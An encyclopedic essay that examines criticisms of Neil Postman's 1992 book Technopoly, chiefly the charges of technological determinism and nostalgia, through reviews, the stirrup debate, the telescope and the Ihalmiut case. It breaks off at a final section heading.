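# Criticisms of Neil Postman's Technopoly: technological determinism and nostalgia

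## What Technopoly argues and how it was first reviewed

Neil Postman's *Technopoly: The Surrender of Culture to Technology* (1992) is a work of social criticism about technology in American life. Postman argues that Americans have given machines and techniques an authority that religion, custom and politics used to share. He calls such a society a Technopoly, and he thought the United States was the only one, with Japan and several European nations trying to follow. Critics have objected to the book since 1992, most often accusing Postman of nostalgia and of technological determinism, the view that the properties of technologies drive social change while human choice plays little or no part.

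When the book came out, Postman had been at New York University for 32 years and chaired its department of communication. He had started as an English teacher and done graduate work in linguistics. At NYU, according to the author note on Goodreads, he created and led the programme in media ecology, the study of media as environments that change how people think and live. The field built on the work of two Canadians, the economic historian Harold Innis and the literary scholar Marshall McLuhan, and Postman draws on both. His best-known earlier book, *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), was almost entirely about television. In C-SPAN's *Technopoly* (1992), a television interview with Brian Lamb broadcast on 30 August, he explained that a single medium had turned out to be too narrow a subject, and that he wanted to describe the system of techniques to which television belonged. The book therefore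 uses "technology" to mean much more than machinery. Its "invisible technologies" include opinion polls, statistics, bureaucratic forms and any other repeatable technique that narrows how people think.

### Tools carry a bias

Postman opens with a legend from Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Theuth shows his inventions to Thamus, an Egyptian king, and promises that writing will improve memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who write will stop exercising their memories, and that pupils will gain a reputation for wisdom they have not earned. Postman thinks the king's one mistake was to see no benefits in writing. But he takes from Thamus the premise on which the rest of the book depends, that the uses people make of a technology follow largely from how it is built. Thamus worries about the act of writing and hardly about what Egyptians will write. On this view, a society can refuse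 a technology, but once it lets one in, the technology "plays out its hand".

Postman argues that every tool has an "ideological bias" that inclines its users toward one way of seeing the world. His example is the school grade, which he traces to William Farish, a Cambridge tutor who in 1792 suggested grading students' papers. Once teachers could give a number to the quality of a thought, Postman argues, people found it natural to give numbers to intelligence, creativity and even sanity, and psychologists and educators came to believe they had no real knowledge without numbers. He calls this idea peculiar, without going so far as to call it stupid or dangerous, and finds it even more peculiar that so few people notice.

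The bias works partly through language. People notice the new words that machines bring, but mostly miss how machines change the meaning of old ones. On C-SPAN, Postman gave the example of "debate". Lincoln and Douglas argued for hours, while a televised candidate gets two minutes to answer a hard question and the opponent gets 60 seconds, yet Americans use the same word for both. Since every institution uses words like "truth" and "information", he thinks a major technology cannot affect only one part of life. He calls such change ecological. Removing the caterpillars from a habitat changes the whole habitat, and printing had likewise changed the whole of Europe fifty years after Gutenberg.

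Postman still considers the effects of a new technology hard to predict. Benedictine monks wanted a mechanical clock to keep their seven daily periods of devotion on time, but by the middle of the fourteenth century it was also regulating the day of workmen and merchants. His argument requires both that the clock lent itself to synchronising people from the start and that its makers could not foresee where this would lead. He also argues, borrowing Innis's phrase "knowledge monopolies", that those who master a new technology gain power and undeserved prestige, and that those who lose out often cheer them on.

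### From tool-using culture to Technopoly

The historical part of the argument sorts societies into three types. In a tool-using culture, people make tools to solve physical problems or to serve religion, art and politics, and a shared belief system limits what they may do with them. Postman puts every society before the seventeenth century in this group. One example of such limits is Pope Innocent II's prohibition of the crossbow in the early twelfth century as "hateful to God". The ban protected only Christians, but Postman replies that his point still holds because a religious authority had jurisdiction over a weapon. A society can also have many tools and still be a tool-using culture. Medieval Europe was full of mills, and Rome depended on its aqueducts. Postman allows for exceptions and admits that the definition "lacks precision".

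Postman uses "technocracy", which ordinarily means rule by experts, for a society in which tools move to the centre of the "thought-world", his word for a culture's shared beliefs and meanings. There they compete with tradition but do not destroy it. Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo prepared the way by undermining the belief that the earth stood at the centre of creation, and Francis Bacon contributed the belief that knowledge exists to improve human life. Technocracy itself began in England in the later eighteenth century, and Postman suggests James Watt's steam engine of 1765 or Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* of 1776 as a starting point. His model technocrat is Richard Arkwright, a barber by trade, who developed the factory system and trained the workers in his cotton-spinning mills, most of them children, to keep pace with the machine. The old beliefs survived alongside the mills. Mark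 Twain wrote lovingly about the number of spindles in a Natchez cotton mill, but he also wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which Postman reads as a celebration of life before technology.

Technopoly begins when the traditional thought-world disappears. Postman defines it as "totalitarian technocracy", a condition in which a culture looks to technology for its authority, its satisfactions and its orders. Following Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, he argues that this kind of totalitarianism needs no bans. The alternatives to Technopoly stay legal and may even stay popular, but become "invisible and therefore irrelevant". This happens as old words such as "religion", "family", "privacy" and "intelligence" slowly take on meanings that suit technology, which leaves people who want to object without the words to do so. The claim is hard to test, because even a full church would not count against it if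 the church's teaching could become irrelevant while people kept attending.

Postman dates the start of technopoly to the fall of 1910, though he concedes that any date is arbitrary. He passes over the rise of Henry Ford, which Huxley had chosen, and the Scopes trial of 1925, over the teaching of evolution in Tennessee. The trial's drama tempted him, but he decided that it concerned science and faith more than faith in technology. From September to November 1910, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated the railroads, heard a request from north-eastern lines to raise freight rates to cover a wage increase. Louis Brandeis, appearing for a trade association that opposed the request, called engineers and industrial managers as witnesses. They testified that the railroads could pay the higher wages and still cut their costs if they adopted "scientific management", the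 system of the engineer Frederick W. Taylor. The commission rejected the request, mostly because it thought the railroads were already making enough money, but the hearings made Taylor a national figure, although he had not attended. In the years that followed, enthusiasts tried his system in the armed forces, the legal profession, the home, the church and the schools.

Postman reads Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) as the first formal statement of what a Technopoly believes: that efficiency is the main goal of human labour and thought, and perhaps the only one; that technical calculation is better than human judgment, which is lax and ambiguous; that whatever nobody can measure either does not exist or has no value; and that experts should guide the affairs of citizens. Postman grants that Taylor designed the system only for industry and hoped it would bring workers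 higher pay and shorter hours. He objects to the later belief that "technique of any kind can do our thinking for us". This is an odd founding event for a book about the power of tools, because it was a lawyer's argument about management and involved no new machine. Either people played a larger part than Postman's premise allows, or he defines "technology" broadly enough to include the lawyer's argument.

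Postman gives four reasons why the United States became a Technopoly first: Americans loved novelty, as Tocqueville had already noticed; capitalists such as Edison and Ford exploited inventions faster than anyone else; technology plainly delivered comfort and hygiene; and Darwin, Marx, Freud and others had weakened older beliefs. He also points to a glut of information. Between the early seventeenth century and the telegraph, he argues, no invention much altered the volume or speed of information, so Western societies had two hundred years to build schools and governments around print. They have had no such pause since. A Technopoly results when those institutions can no longer sort the incoming information and people turn to still more technology for direction.

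Postman calls the computer a "near-perfect machine" for Technopoly because it encourages people to think of themselves as information processors and to accept its output as a verdict for which no one is accountable. His proposed remedies are modest. He wants readers to become "loving resistance fighters" who never accept technology as part of the natural order, and he wants schools to teach the history of every subject along with the subject itself.

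### The first reviews

Kirkus Reviews (1991) reviewed the book in its 1 December issue, almost three months before publication. The reviewer called it "amusing, learned, and prickling with intelligence" and placed Postman well ahead of the "Allan Bloomians", admirers of the philosopher whose *The Closing of the American Mind* had been a bestseller in 1987. The reviewer did not question the three-stage history or the account of how tools act.

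*Needed*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of 29 April 1992, was nearly as warm. The reviewer found Postman's style comfortable and "his reasoning hard to ignore", and said he was not a cranky hermit but had taught in a major city for three decades. The reviewer also praised him for wanting to "reclaim the old family estates", where people had more community and a deeper grasp of nature and the Creator, but did not ask how many people had ever lived on such estates. That compliment reads differently beside later criticism of Postman's nostalgia.

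The trade press was cooler. The *Publishers Weekly* notice of the hardcover, which Bookmate reprints, called the arguments "sometimes strained", citing Postman's description of the Bible as an "information control mechanism", and complained that he offered "almost no solutions". It still amounted to a recommendation, as the reviewer called the book an "erudite jeremiad" and liked best the passages on social scientists as storytellers. The same notice credited Postman with a mixture of provocative insights and "oft-heard criticism". Publishers Weekly's *Technopoly* (1993), a single sentence on the paperback dated 29 March, used the harsher phrase "provocative insights and cliched criticisms". Postman had little basis for disputing the lack of novelty, since his introduction names Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Ivan Illich among the people who had made the case before him.

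By the time of the C-SPAN interview, the book was in its fourth printing and college teachers were assigning it. Postman guessed that about 50,000 copies were out. He told Lamb that most reviewers wanted to talk about his attack on social science. Some had evidently also called him a romantic, because he raised the charge himself, saying, "I'm not a romantic completely." He added that machinery had been the best hope for most of the people who ever lived.

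Specialist publications then reviewed the book, among them *Christianity Today* (Jolley, 1993) and the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* (Mohr, 1994). In the Association for Computing Machinery's *SIGCAS Computers and Society*, De Palma (1995) praised an "elegant little book" and recommended it as a defence against the "blather about computer technology" in the daily news, but called its argument "good, if not entirely sufficient". Kaplan (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine*, noted that Postman takes care to say that technologies both give and take away, but is far more interested in "gloomy prognostications" than in sunny ones. Alexander Star in *The New Republic* (1992), Stuart Weir in *The Nation* (1992) and Simon Penny in *Leonardo* (1997) went further and attacked the theory.

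Postman anticipated Kaplan's complaint. A few pages into the book he lists himself, "or so I am accused", among the one-eyed prophets who "speak only of burdens". He argues that the enthusiasts are so loud that somebody has to dissent, but concedes that one-sidedness is still an error. He also told Lamb that he had mostly emphasised the bad part. These candid admissions concern only his emphasis. A writer who deliberately leaves out the benefits of television can still be wrong about how it works or what life was like before it.

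Most of the lasting objections are of that second sort. Critics charge Postman with determinism, for writing as though people have little say in how tools affect them, and with nostalgia for an age of faith in which, as he acknowledges, most people were poor and powerless peasants. They also find his evidence thin, because he supports a theory of all human societies with a series of anecdotes. And they think he misjudged computers, which he dismissed in 1992 as useless for solving people's most serious problems.

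## The charge of technological determinism

Whether the charge of determinism is fair depends on which kind the critic means. A strong determinist holds that a tool fixes the outcome, so any society with the printing press would eventually have a Reformation. A weak determinist holds that a tool makes some outcomes more likely, so the press helped Luther but would have done less in a Europe with no quarrel about Rome. Few people would object to the weak version. Historians usually use the word as an accusation. In the textbook chapter *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Jessica Hemming explains that they apply it to writers who rely too heavily on one kind of cause, often implying that the writer has oversimplified.

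Postman wrote sentences that fit both versions. He says that the uses of any technology are "largely determined by the structure of the technology itself". "Largely" leaves room for other causes, and the sentence is about how people use a tool, which is a narrower matter than what kind of society they end up with. Taken alone, the claim is weak and sensible, since a telegraph, for example, cannot broadcast a film.

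Postman's next claim, that an admitted technology "plays out its hand" and "does what it is designed to do", is stronger, because it leaves people only the choice of whether to admit the technology. "Designed" also cannot mean what the inventor intended. Postman himself describes Gutenberg as a devout Catholic who would have been horrified to hear Luther call printing "God's highest act of grace". If the press did what it was designed to do, Gutenberg knew nothing of that design, and later writers can infer it only from what happened, which makes the claim difficult to disprove.

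Postman's claim that "one significant change generates total change" is about how far effects spread, not whether they are the same everywhere. His ecological comparison even suggests that they vary, since what happens to a habitat without caterpillars depends on which birds and plants live there. But Postman does not draw that conclusion. He writes that a new technology "changes everything", and he opens his history with Marx's remark that the hand-loom gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. He calls the remark useful, though it is about as strong as determinism gets. He also thinks technological change is "wildly unpredictable", but this does not answer the charge, because a process can be unpredictable without involving any choice, as the weather is.

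Elsewhere Postman is more careful. He calls it an "inadmissible simplification" to trace the Enlightenment solely to technology, and he says capitalism would have been impossible without the mechanical clock, which leaves room for other causes. He tends to state the general principle strongly and particular cases more cautiously. The stirrup is an exception, and it makes a good test because historians have argued about it for decades.

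### The stirrup

In Postman's account, medieval theology mostly kept tools under control, and the stirrup is perhaps the most interesting exception. He took the story from the American historian Lynn White Jr. *Determined disjunction* (2019), a chapter on the reputation of White's book *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), notes that the book did much to create the study of medieval technology.

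Hemming sets out White's argument that the stirrup led to feudalism. Stirrups brace a rider, so he can strike much harder with a lance. Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, noticed this in the 730s when his contemporaries had not, and moved his army from infantry towards cavalry. The Franks developed a winged spear for the new fighters. Warriors now needed land on which to raise and keep warhorses, and Martel granted it to them in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. This exchange is the core of what historians used to call feudalism, and over the next two generations Martel's successors carried it across much of Europe. White also cited the Franks' switch from throwing axes to long swords and lances, which suit a man on a horse.

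Postman tells the stirrup story in a paragraph, ending with the pun that the stirrup "was in the saddle" and took feudal society where it would not otherwise have gone. In White's version, Martel sees an opportunity and reorganises his army and his land. Postman leaves out that decision and writes that landholders "found it necessary" to secure cavalry and that the knights seized church lands. He treats the clock similarly on the next page. He dates its turn to commerce to 1370, when Charles V ordered the citizens of Paris to regulate their working lives by the bells of the palace clock and made the churches follow it in disregard of the canonical hours. Postman calls this a clear example of "a tool being employed" to loosen the authority of the church, but he does not dwell on the king's role in employing it.

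Historians criticized White almost immediately. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton reviewed him in *Past & Present* in 1963 under the title "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough", with Sawyer writing the section on the stirrup. His main objection was that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable". Even if White had his dates right, an army could adopt stirrups without any change in landholding, so something besides the stirrup has to explain why landholding changed among the Franks. This objection applies more strongly to Postman's version, which leaves out the role White gave Martel in the change.

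The dates were also wrong. In 1970 D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published articles that, in Hemming's judgment, largely demolished White's evidence. According to a 2016 MIT OpenCourseWare commentary, Bachrach did the most damage by arguing that Martel's armies hardly used the stirrup. White never replied. In 1995 the military historian Matthew Bennett concluded from surviving pictures that western riders adopted the stirrup at least a century later than the story requires.

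A lancer may also not need stirrups at all. Peter Connolly spent years rebuilding Roman cavalry saddles from archaeological finds, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tried one on her own horse. Hemming reports that the saddle's four horns held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance. People who had stirrups did not always use them as White expected, either. Philippe Contamine pointed out that the Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but did not use them at Hastings in 1066, and that Norman horsemen in the Bayeux Tapestry, feet in their stirrups, are often still throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. By White's dating, the stirrup had already had more than three hundred years to change how people fought.

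Stephen Morillo later offered a political explanation for the rise of cavalry. Good infantry needs a government strong enough to train it, whereas noble families who own horses will raise their sons as cavalrymen on their own. Mounted warriors therefore tend to dominate where central government is weak, as it was in eighth-century Europe and at times in Japan and China. On this account, political conditions led to the rise of cavalry, and the stirrup was just a convenience.

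Postman wrote 22 years after Bachrach but still said that White had "meticulously detailed" the case. He is not alone in repeating it, as Hemming found nearly the same story in the 2021 edition of a well-respected undergraduate textbook. White could sound more cautious than his admirers. In an address on how to assess new technologies, he told historians that assessors needed to understand the "complexity and ramifications" of past technological change.

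Losing the stirrup example weakens Postman's argument less than one might expect. He offered it as an exception to his rule that medieval belief governed medieval tools, so the rule looks stronger without it, though his premise about how tools affect society looks weaker.

### Makers, users and "ideological beings"

Alexander Star, in *The New Republic* (1992), complained that Postman neglects the "actual development, adaptation and regulation of technology". After something is invented, companies redesign it, buyers find unplanned uses for it, and legislatures regulate it, all of which shape its effects. A history that leaves this out will make almost any outcome look as if the invention had made it inevitable.

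Star also thought that new tools can create a new environment without extinguishing older beliefs or people's ability to act on them. This challenges Postman's definition of a Technopoly, in which older beliefs are supposed to vanish. One of Postman's own examples supports Star. The fundamentalists at the Scopes trial, he writes, had automobiles, electricity and machine-made clothing, used the telegraph and the radio, and were eager to share in the benefits of American technology. They also believed in Genesis. Postman stresses that they lost, "and lost badly", and that those who agreed with them had to live in an intellectual backwater from then on. That may be true, but by his own account they lost to the authority of science, and their cars and radios had left their faith intact.

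Stuart Weir objected in *The Nation* (1992) that technologies are not "ideological beings" that take near-anthropomorphic control of what people love and believe. Simon Penny made a similar complaint in *Leonardo* (1997). Postman gives grounds for it when he writes that technology "imperiously commandeers" our vocabulary, that tools "bid to become the culture", and that media make war on one another. These phrases can be defended as metaphors for the more modest idea that a tool predisposes its users to see things in a certain way, but they tend to appear exactly where a sentence ought to say who did what. Postman knew the danger, because in his chapter on computers he sharply criticizes bank tellers who explain that "the computers are down", as though no person at the bank were responsible.

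Weir also claimed that new technologies have had remarkably little effect on existing beliefs. That claim is as sweeping as any of Postman's, and it is hard to reconcile with how printed Bibles weakened the authority of priests.

Sociologists writing about determinist arguments in general raise two further objections. David Croteau and William Hoynes, in their textbook *Media/Society* (2003), hold that such arguments underestimate the agency of the people who use a technology. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (second edition, 1999), start with a technology's development, before it has any users. Social shaping is the research tradition that studies how interests, institutions and users decide what a technology becomes. If its findings are right, the "structure" from which Postman derives a tool's uses is the result of decisions that could have been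 different.

Postman's chapter on medicine can be used to test both objections, though he did not intend it that way. He reports that American doctors performed six times as many cardiac bypass operations per head as English doctors, while life expectancy in the two countries was about the same. American doctors also prescribed about twice as many antibiotics as doctors in Britain, and American women were two to three times as likely as European women to have a hysterectomy. Surgeons in both America and England knew how to do a bypass, so the existence of the operation cannot explain the difference in rates.

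Postman attributes medicine's reliance on machines partly to people and institutions. He blames an aggressive medical tradition going back to Benjamin Rush, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, who advised doctors to bleed patients until four-fifths of their blood was gone. He also blames patients who sue when a doctor has left some machine unused, and insurers who pay for procedures but not for time spent talking. He writes that the stethoscope "could not by itself have made such ideas stick", referring to the idea that instruments are more trustworthy than patients. Manners played a part in the stethoscope's invention, since René Laënnec rolled some paper into a tube in 1816 because his patient was too stout for the usual methods and too young and female for him to feel easy about putting his ear to her chest.

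Postman concludes that technology "creates its own imperatives" and that doctors are used by their machines. This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence he has just given for it. A weak determinist could accept most of the chapter, and so could MacKenzie and Wajcman.

In *The postman always rings twice*, Rob Horning argues that the problem goes deeper than Postman's theory of technology, to a "larger fatalism about the human condition" that he finds mostly in *Amusing Ourselves to Death*. In his reading, Postman takes it as self-evident that people would rather feel than think, so any technology that offers them comfort is bound to win, and its popularity proves it both powerful and worthless. Horning also objects that Postman stops short of criticising capitalism. Postman recasts a struggle between groups with money at stake as a clash between print and television as ways of knowing,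 and resistance becomes a "strictly personal matter" of resisting one's own worst instincts. Horning connects this with what the technology scholar Lee Vinsel named "criti-hype" in 2021, the habit of believing a company's most extravagant claims and repeating them as warnings.

### What Postman concedes

The charge is partly unfair to *Technopoly*. Postman's explanation of why the United States became the first Technopoly is the best evidence that he was not a strong determinist. Only one of his four causes, the comfort that technology delivered, concerns the machines. The other three concern people and what they believed. By his own account, England had factories first but did not become a Technopoly.

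Postman also discusses capitalism. He names Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford among the men who persuaded Americans that the future need have no connection to the past, and says entrepreneurs avoid mentioning the drawbacks of technological change because doing so would be bad for business. In medicine, he points to the growing influence of drug companies and instrument makers. Horning could still object, since Postman cares much more about the robber barons' contempt for tradition than about what they owned. But Postman adds that his four causes needed a glut of information to take full effect. He traces the origins of that glut to the printing press, so technology still plays a large part in the outcome.

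The final chapter describes how individuals can resist Technopoly, which would be pointless if tools fixed outcomes. Postman's "loving resistance fighters" ignore a poll unless they know what the pollster asked and why. They refuse to treat efficiency as the chief goal of human relations, and when they "reach out and touch someone", a phrase from telephone advertisements, they expect that person to be in the same room. They are "loving" because they hold on to the stories that Postman says once made America the hope of the world. His example is the papier-mâché Statue of Liberty that Chinese students built in Tiananmen Square. He also writes that every technology is "a product of a particular economic and political context", which is consistent with MacKenzie and Wajcman's position, but he does not revise the earlier chapters to reflect this.

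Horning is nearly right about the remedy. Postman does say that political action and social policy are useful, and he mentions the environmental movement and possible legal restrictions on computers, but he then spends the rest of the book on the school curriculum. This is odd, because a few pages earlier he praises the Vietnam War protests as perhaps the only case in history of public opinion forcing a government to change its foreign policy. He does not ask whether public opinion could also force changes to a technology.

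### Can people still say no?

In Postman's accounts of the past, organised resistance fails. He argues that the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were trying to keep the rights and customs that had protected them, and were neither childish nor naive. "They lost," he adds, and so did every other nineteenth-century objector. If later objectors sometimes win after a technology is already in wide use, then its course is not fixed once it is admitted.

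Cal Newport thinks they have begun to win. In *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly*, published in The New Yorker in December 2023, he recalls a 2016 *New York Times* article in which he advised people to give up social media for the good of their careers. The paper printed a point-by-point rebuttal two weeks later, and a radio programme surprised him with two guests brought in to argue against him. Newport saw this reaction as Technopoly making an alternative invisible. But the article had topped the paper's list of most e-mailed pieces, which makes it hard to call the alternative invisible.

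Newport believes the mood changed after that year's presidential election, when conservatives began to worry about censorship on the platforms and liberals about foreign disinformation. By 2023 he could point to the Writers Guild of America, which had won limits on the use of AI in its contract with film and television producers, and to the Authors Guild, which was suing OpenAI over the use of copyrighted books. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had suggested that parents band together to keep their children off social media until 16 or later. Newport calls the new attitude "techno-selectionism", in which people keep inventing things but refuse those that do more harm than good. In *Standing Up to Technology*, a post on his blog, he wrote that "the age of technopoly seems to be ending".

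His examples vary in strength. Murthy was only making a suggestion, and the authors had sued but not yet won. The writers' contract is better evidence, because a union negotiated binding limits on how employers could use a tool. It is also the kind of collective action that Postman scarcely discusses and Horning wants more of. None of this proves that Postman was wrong about 1992, since a country can stop being a Technopoly. But if a screenwriters' strike and some worried parents can start to end the condition he described, in which alternatives disappear from view, he was wrong to call it "totalitarian."

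In November 2026 resistance of this kind reached the ballot, when Americans voted on measures against data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. It is hard to call an alternative invisible when people can vote for it. Postman always allowed that a culture could refuse a technology entry, but it would be a stretch to count these measures as an example, because chatbots were already in use all over the country and the people behind the measures were trying to interfere with a technology long after it had arrived.

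A ballot is weaker evidence against what Postman says about the thought-world. A town can reject a data center because of its electricity bills or water supply, but those are measurable objections, and the town might reject an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Postman feared that Americans would lose the words for any other kind of objection, such as that a machine was doing something a person ought to do. A vote does not show which kind of objection the voters had in mind. Postman makes much the same complaint about opinion polls, where a yes or no reveals very little about what a person thinks.

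## The charges of nostalgia and thin evidence

To show that a society has lost something, a writer needs a fair picture of what people had before and some measure of how much of it is gone. Critics who call Postman nostalgic think his picture of the past is too favorable, while those who find his evidence thin object that he rarely measures anything. Both criticisms suggest that Americans may have lost less than he claims, either because life before Technopoly was worse than he thought or because more of it survives.

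### The comforts of theology

Postman's main example of a tool-using culture is medieval Europe. He writes that its theologians worked out how people should relate to God, nature, each other and their tools. They held that all knowledge and goodness come from God, so every human enterprise had to serve Him. Postman compares such a belief system to a new deck of cards. Someone who has turned over the ace through the nine of spades expects the ten, and would be surprised by a three of diamonds. Modern people, in his comparison, have a shuffled deck, so no card surprises them.

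Postman comes closest to nostalgia when he discusses religious belief. "How comforting it must have been," he writes, to have a priest explain the death of a loved one, and he calls a world without random events an "irreplaceable gift of theology". He quotes nobody who received such explanations, some of which were terrible. A priest might tell a mother that her unbaptised baby could never enter heaven, or tell a town that it had brought the plague on itself.

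Religious belief also restrained the use of tools less than Postman suggests. Christians went on shooting each other with crossbows after Innocent II's ban, and Richard I of England died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Postman guesses that Leonardo da Vinci kept his design for a submarine secret because it would not find favour with God. But Leonardo wrote in his notebooks that he withheld it because evil men would use it to sink ships and drown their crews.

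Postman does not claim that older cultures controlled their tools perfectly, and he gives some counterexamples himself. Prostitutes looked for customers at the mills where farmers brought their grain, so in the twelfth century Saint Bernard tried to close the mills. He failed because the economy had come to depend on them. Postman also tells of an African community whose members believed that they had to light a new fire after every act of sex. Someone had to fetch a burning stick from a neighbour's hut, which made adultery hard to hide until matches arrived.

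Postman also sometimes relies on little evidence, as in his story about matches. The story comes from the Dutch sociologist Egbert de Vries by way of the futurist Alvin Toffler, and Postman does not name the community. Toffler had only asked whether matches changed what people thought of adultery. Postman replies that "we can be sure" some values changed, but reports nothing that anyone in the community said about it.

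The bluntest attacks on Postman's view of the past come from bloggers. Brikman (2023), in *'Technopoly' by Neil Postman*, agrees that people have lost something to technology but calls tradition and religion "double-edged swords" too. He writes that older societies told people to have faith whatever the evidence and to stay in the class they were born into. Technology Liberation Front's *Are You An Internet Optimist or Pessimist?* (2010) treats *Technopoly* as a near-perfect statement of the pessimist's creed and describes nostalgia as a common theme among such critics. The post calls it impossible to believe that people were better off when they had little information and little power. Neither post looks closely at medieval history, and the 2010 post's complaint about nostalgia is aimed at many writers, not just Postman.

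Horning calls Postman's arguments "basically reactionary" and says that religion, which Postman offers as a defence against domination, has long been a technology of domination itself. This objection is hard to dismiss because Postman counts opinion polls and bureaucratic forms as invisible technologies, and it is not obvious why church courts or a confessor's list of penances should not count too. Medieval Europe would then look more like a culture dominated by a particular set of techniques than one that governed them.

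Postman never proposes going back, however. He borrows Hobbes's phrase "nasty, brutish and short" for the lives of medieval peasants, and thinks that by the nineteenth century most people would not have exchanged their lives for a place in a godly, integrated culture. He also rejects any fundamentalism that puts people to death for blasphemy. After he died in October 2003, an obituary in The New Atlantis praised him for making readers recollect the past to see the present more clearly. On that reading, he uses the Middle Ages as a contrast with the present, though an inaccurate contrast would make the present look stranger than it is.

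Some of Postman's defenders distrust the charge of nostalgia. The Frailest Thing, a blog about technology, groups warnings against "romanticizing the past" with the taunt that critics of big technology companies want to return to horses and buggies. Its author detects anxiety about "upholding the superiority of the present". Some accusers may well feel that anxiety, but their motives have no bearing on whether Postman's picture of the past is accurate, including whether medieval people found their priests comforting.

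Even complete knowledge of the past would not settle whether the change was a loss. Mary Tiles and Hans Oberdiek, in *Living in a Technological Culture* (1995), point out that pessimists about technology start from a particular list of human goods: artistic creativity, intellectual culture, personal relationships and religion. Optimists instead value reason in the service of free will, and they judge technology by how well it serves human ends. Both sets of values are reasonable, and historical evidence cannot show that one of them is correct.

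Postman comes close to this disagreement early in the book, when he quotes Freud asking what good it is to reduce infant mortality if parents must then have fewer children. An enthusiast would answer that hygiene, telephones and ocean liners have made life longer and more agreeable. Postman says he would make that argument too, but moves on because "it is not necessary at this point to pursue it". It would have been worth pursuing, because a reader who values a child's survival more than a shared cosmology can accept every fact in his history and still think the exchange was a good one.

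### Huck, Jim and the nineteenth century

Postman is fonder of nineteenth-century America than of the Middle Ages. Factories were spreading, he writes, but the country still had "holy men and the concept of sin", regional pride, traditional families and respect for the wisdom of the elderly. Living by these older beliefs was "not easy, but it was possible". He finds the "enduring spirituality of pretechnological man" in Huck and Jim's river journey in *Huckleberry Finn*.

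This leaves out that Jim is a slave, and that he escapes because he has heard that his owner, Miss Watson, may sell him down the river to New Orleans. Miss Watson is also the pious woman who teaches Huck to pray. When Huck decides to help Jim, he believes he is committing a sin, and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." In this novel, the concept of sin and regional tradition both support the slaveholder. Postman could fairly answer that Huck acts out of personal loyalty, which is on Postman's list of preindustrial values. But then those values conflict, and Huck has to defy most of his community's beliefs to do the decent thing.

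Elsewhere Postman gives the machine age considerable credit. Technocracy, he writes, increased respect for the average person and helped bring political and religious freedom to a mass public. The nineteenth century extended public education, laid the foundation of the modern labour union and spread literacy through libraries and magazines such as the *Saturday Evening Post*, which published Emerson, Hawthorne and Poe. Postman was therefore not simply longing for an age of faith. If these pages are nostalgic, it is for a period when machines and tradition were both strong enough to restrain each other.

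Postman could be nostalgic about machines as well. Although he was best known for attacking television, he thought it had once been better. In *Home Alone with Technology*, an interview recorded in Iowa City after the book came out, he told Clark that American writers had produced roughly 1,500 original dramas for live television between 1948 and about 1953.

In the same conversation, Postman complained that the country was "turning to tribalism", with black, Asian and Hispanic Americans each wanting their own schools and people no longer thinking of themselves as Americans. But many states had required separate schools for black children by law until 1954, so the earlier unity had never included everyone. A reader's review on the site Cannonball Read (2022) objected to a similar passage in *Technopoly*. In it, Postman considers the complaint that the story of Western civilisation leaves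 out women, black people, American Indians and others, and concludes that if this is right, education "must become a tribal affair". The reviewer called this a "bizarre and unnecessary leap", arguing that more perspectives could give a culture more symbols to share.

Postman partly agrees with that reviewer a few pages later. He writes that there is "no definitive history of anything", and wants pupils to learn why Russians, Chinese people and American Indians describe the same events differently from American schoolbooks. He does not explain how this fits with his worry about tribes.

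### The telescope and the rifle

Postman's history of loss relies heavily on two examples. He uses one to explain how the West lost its confidence that God cared about human beings, and the other is his most extreme case of a tool destroying a culture.

Postman ranks the telescope above the clock and the printing press because it brought down the "moral center of gravity in the West". He argues that people had inferred from the earth's place at the centre that God took a special interest in them. But he admits that Copernicus and Tycho Brahe worked without a telescope and that Kepler did part of his work without one, so the telescope can only have finished what they began.

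Dennis Danielson, a Milton scholar who also writes on the history of astronomy, challenged this story in "The Great Copernican Cliché" (2001). He argued that in the older cosmology the centre was where heavy, corruptible matter sank, not a place of honour. Dante put Hell at the bottom. Galileo thought he was promoting the earth by placing it among the planets, and insisted that it was not the dump where the universe's filth collected. Danielson traced the idea that Copernicus had humiliated humanity to later writers, beginning in seventeenth-century France. He was criticising a cliché that many scientists and historians repeat, rather than *Technopoly* in particular, but Postman's version closely matches it.

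Postman's literary evidence is also weaker than it looks. He quotes Milton's "dark / Illimitable ocean, without bound" as evidence that Galileo's telescope caused desolation, but in *Paradise Lost* those lines describe Chaos as Satan sees it from the gates of Hell. Some scholars think the telescope gave Milton his sense of vast space, and Pascal found the silence of infinite space frightening, so the new astronomy may have unsettled people by revealing the size of the universe. That would support part of Postman's claim, but not the inference that humanity was special because the earth was central.

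The second example concerns the Ihalmiut, an inland Inuit people of northern Canada. Postman says that they replaced the bow with the rifle early in the twentieth century, and that this led to the "eradication" of their culture. His only source is *People of the Deer* (1952) by Farley Mowat, a popular Canadian author. A. E. Porsild, a botanist with long experience of the Arctic, attacked the book's accuracy the year it came out. In 1996 the journalist John Goddard reported in *Saturday Night* magazine that Mowat had spent far less time in the region than his books implied. Neither man was responding to Postman, who could not have known of Goddard's later article, although Porsild's review had been available for forty years.

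Mowat blamed more than the rifle. In his account, traders drew the Ihalmiut into trapping foxes and buying ammunition, then left when fur prices fell, and hunters who had given up the bow had nothing to shoot with. As with the stirrup, Postman describes the tool but leaves out most of the people who made decisions about it. The Ihalmiut, whose descendants call themselves Ahiarmiut, suffered terribly but were not eradicated. In the 1950s the Canadian government repeatedly moved them to places where they could not feed themselves, and some starved. Survivors and their families were present when the government apologised in 2019.

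### Chocolate éclairs

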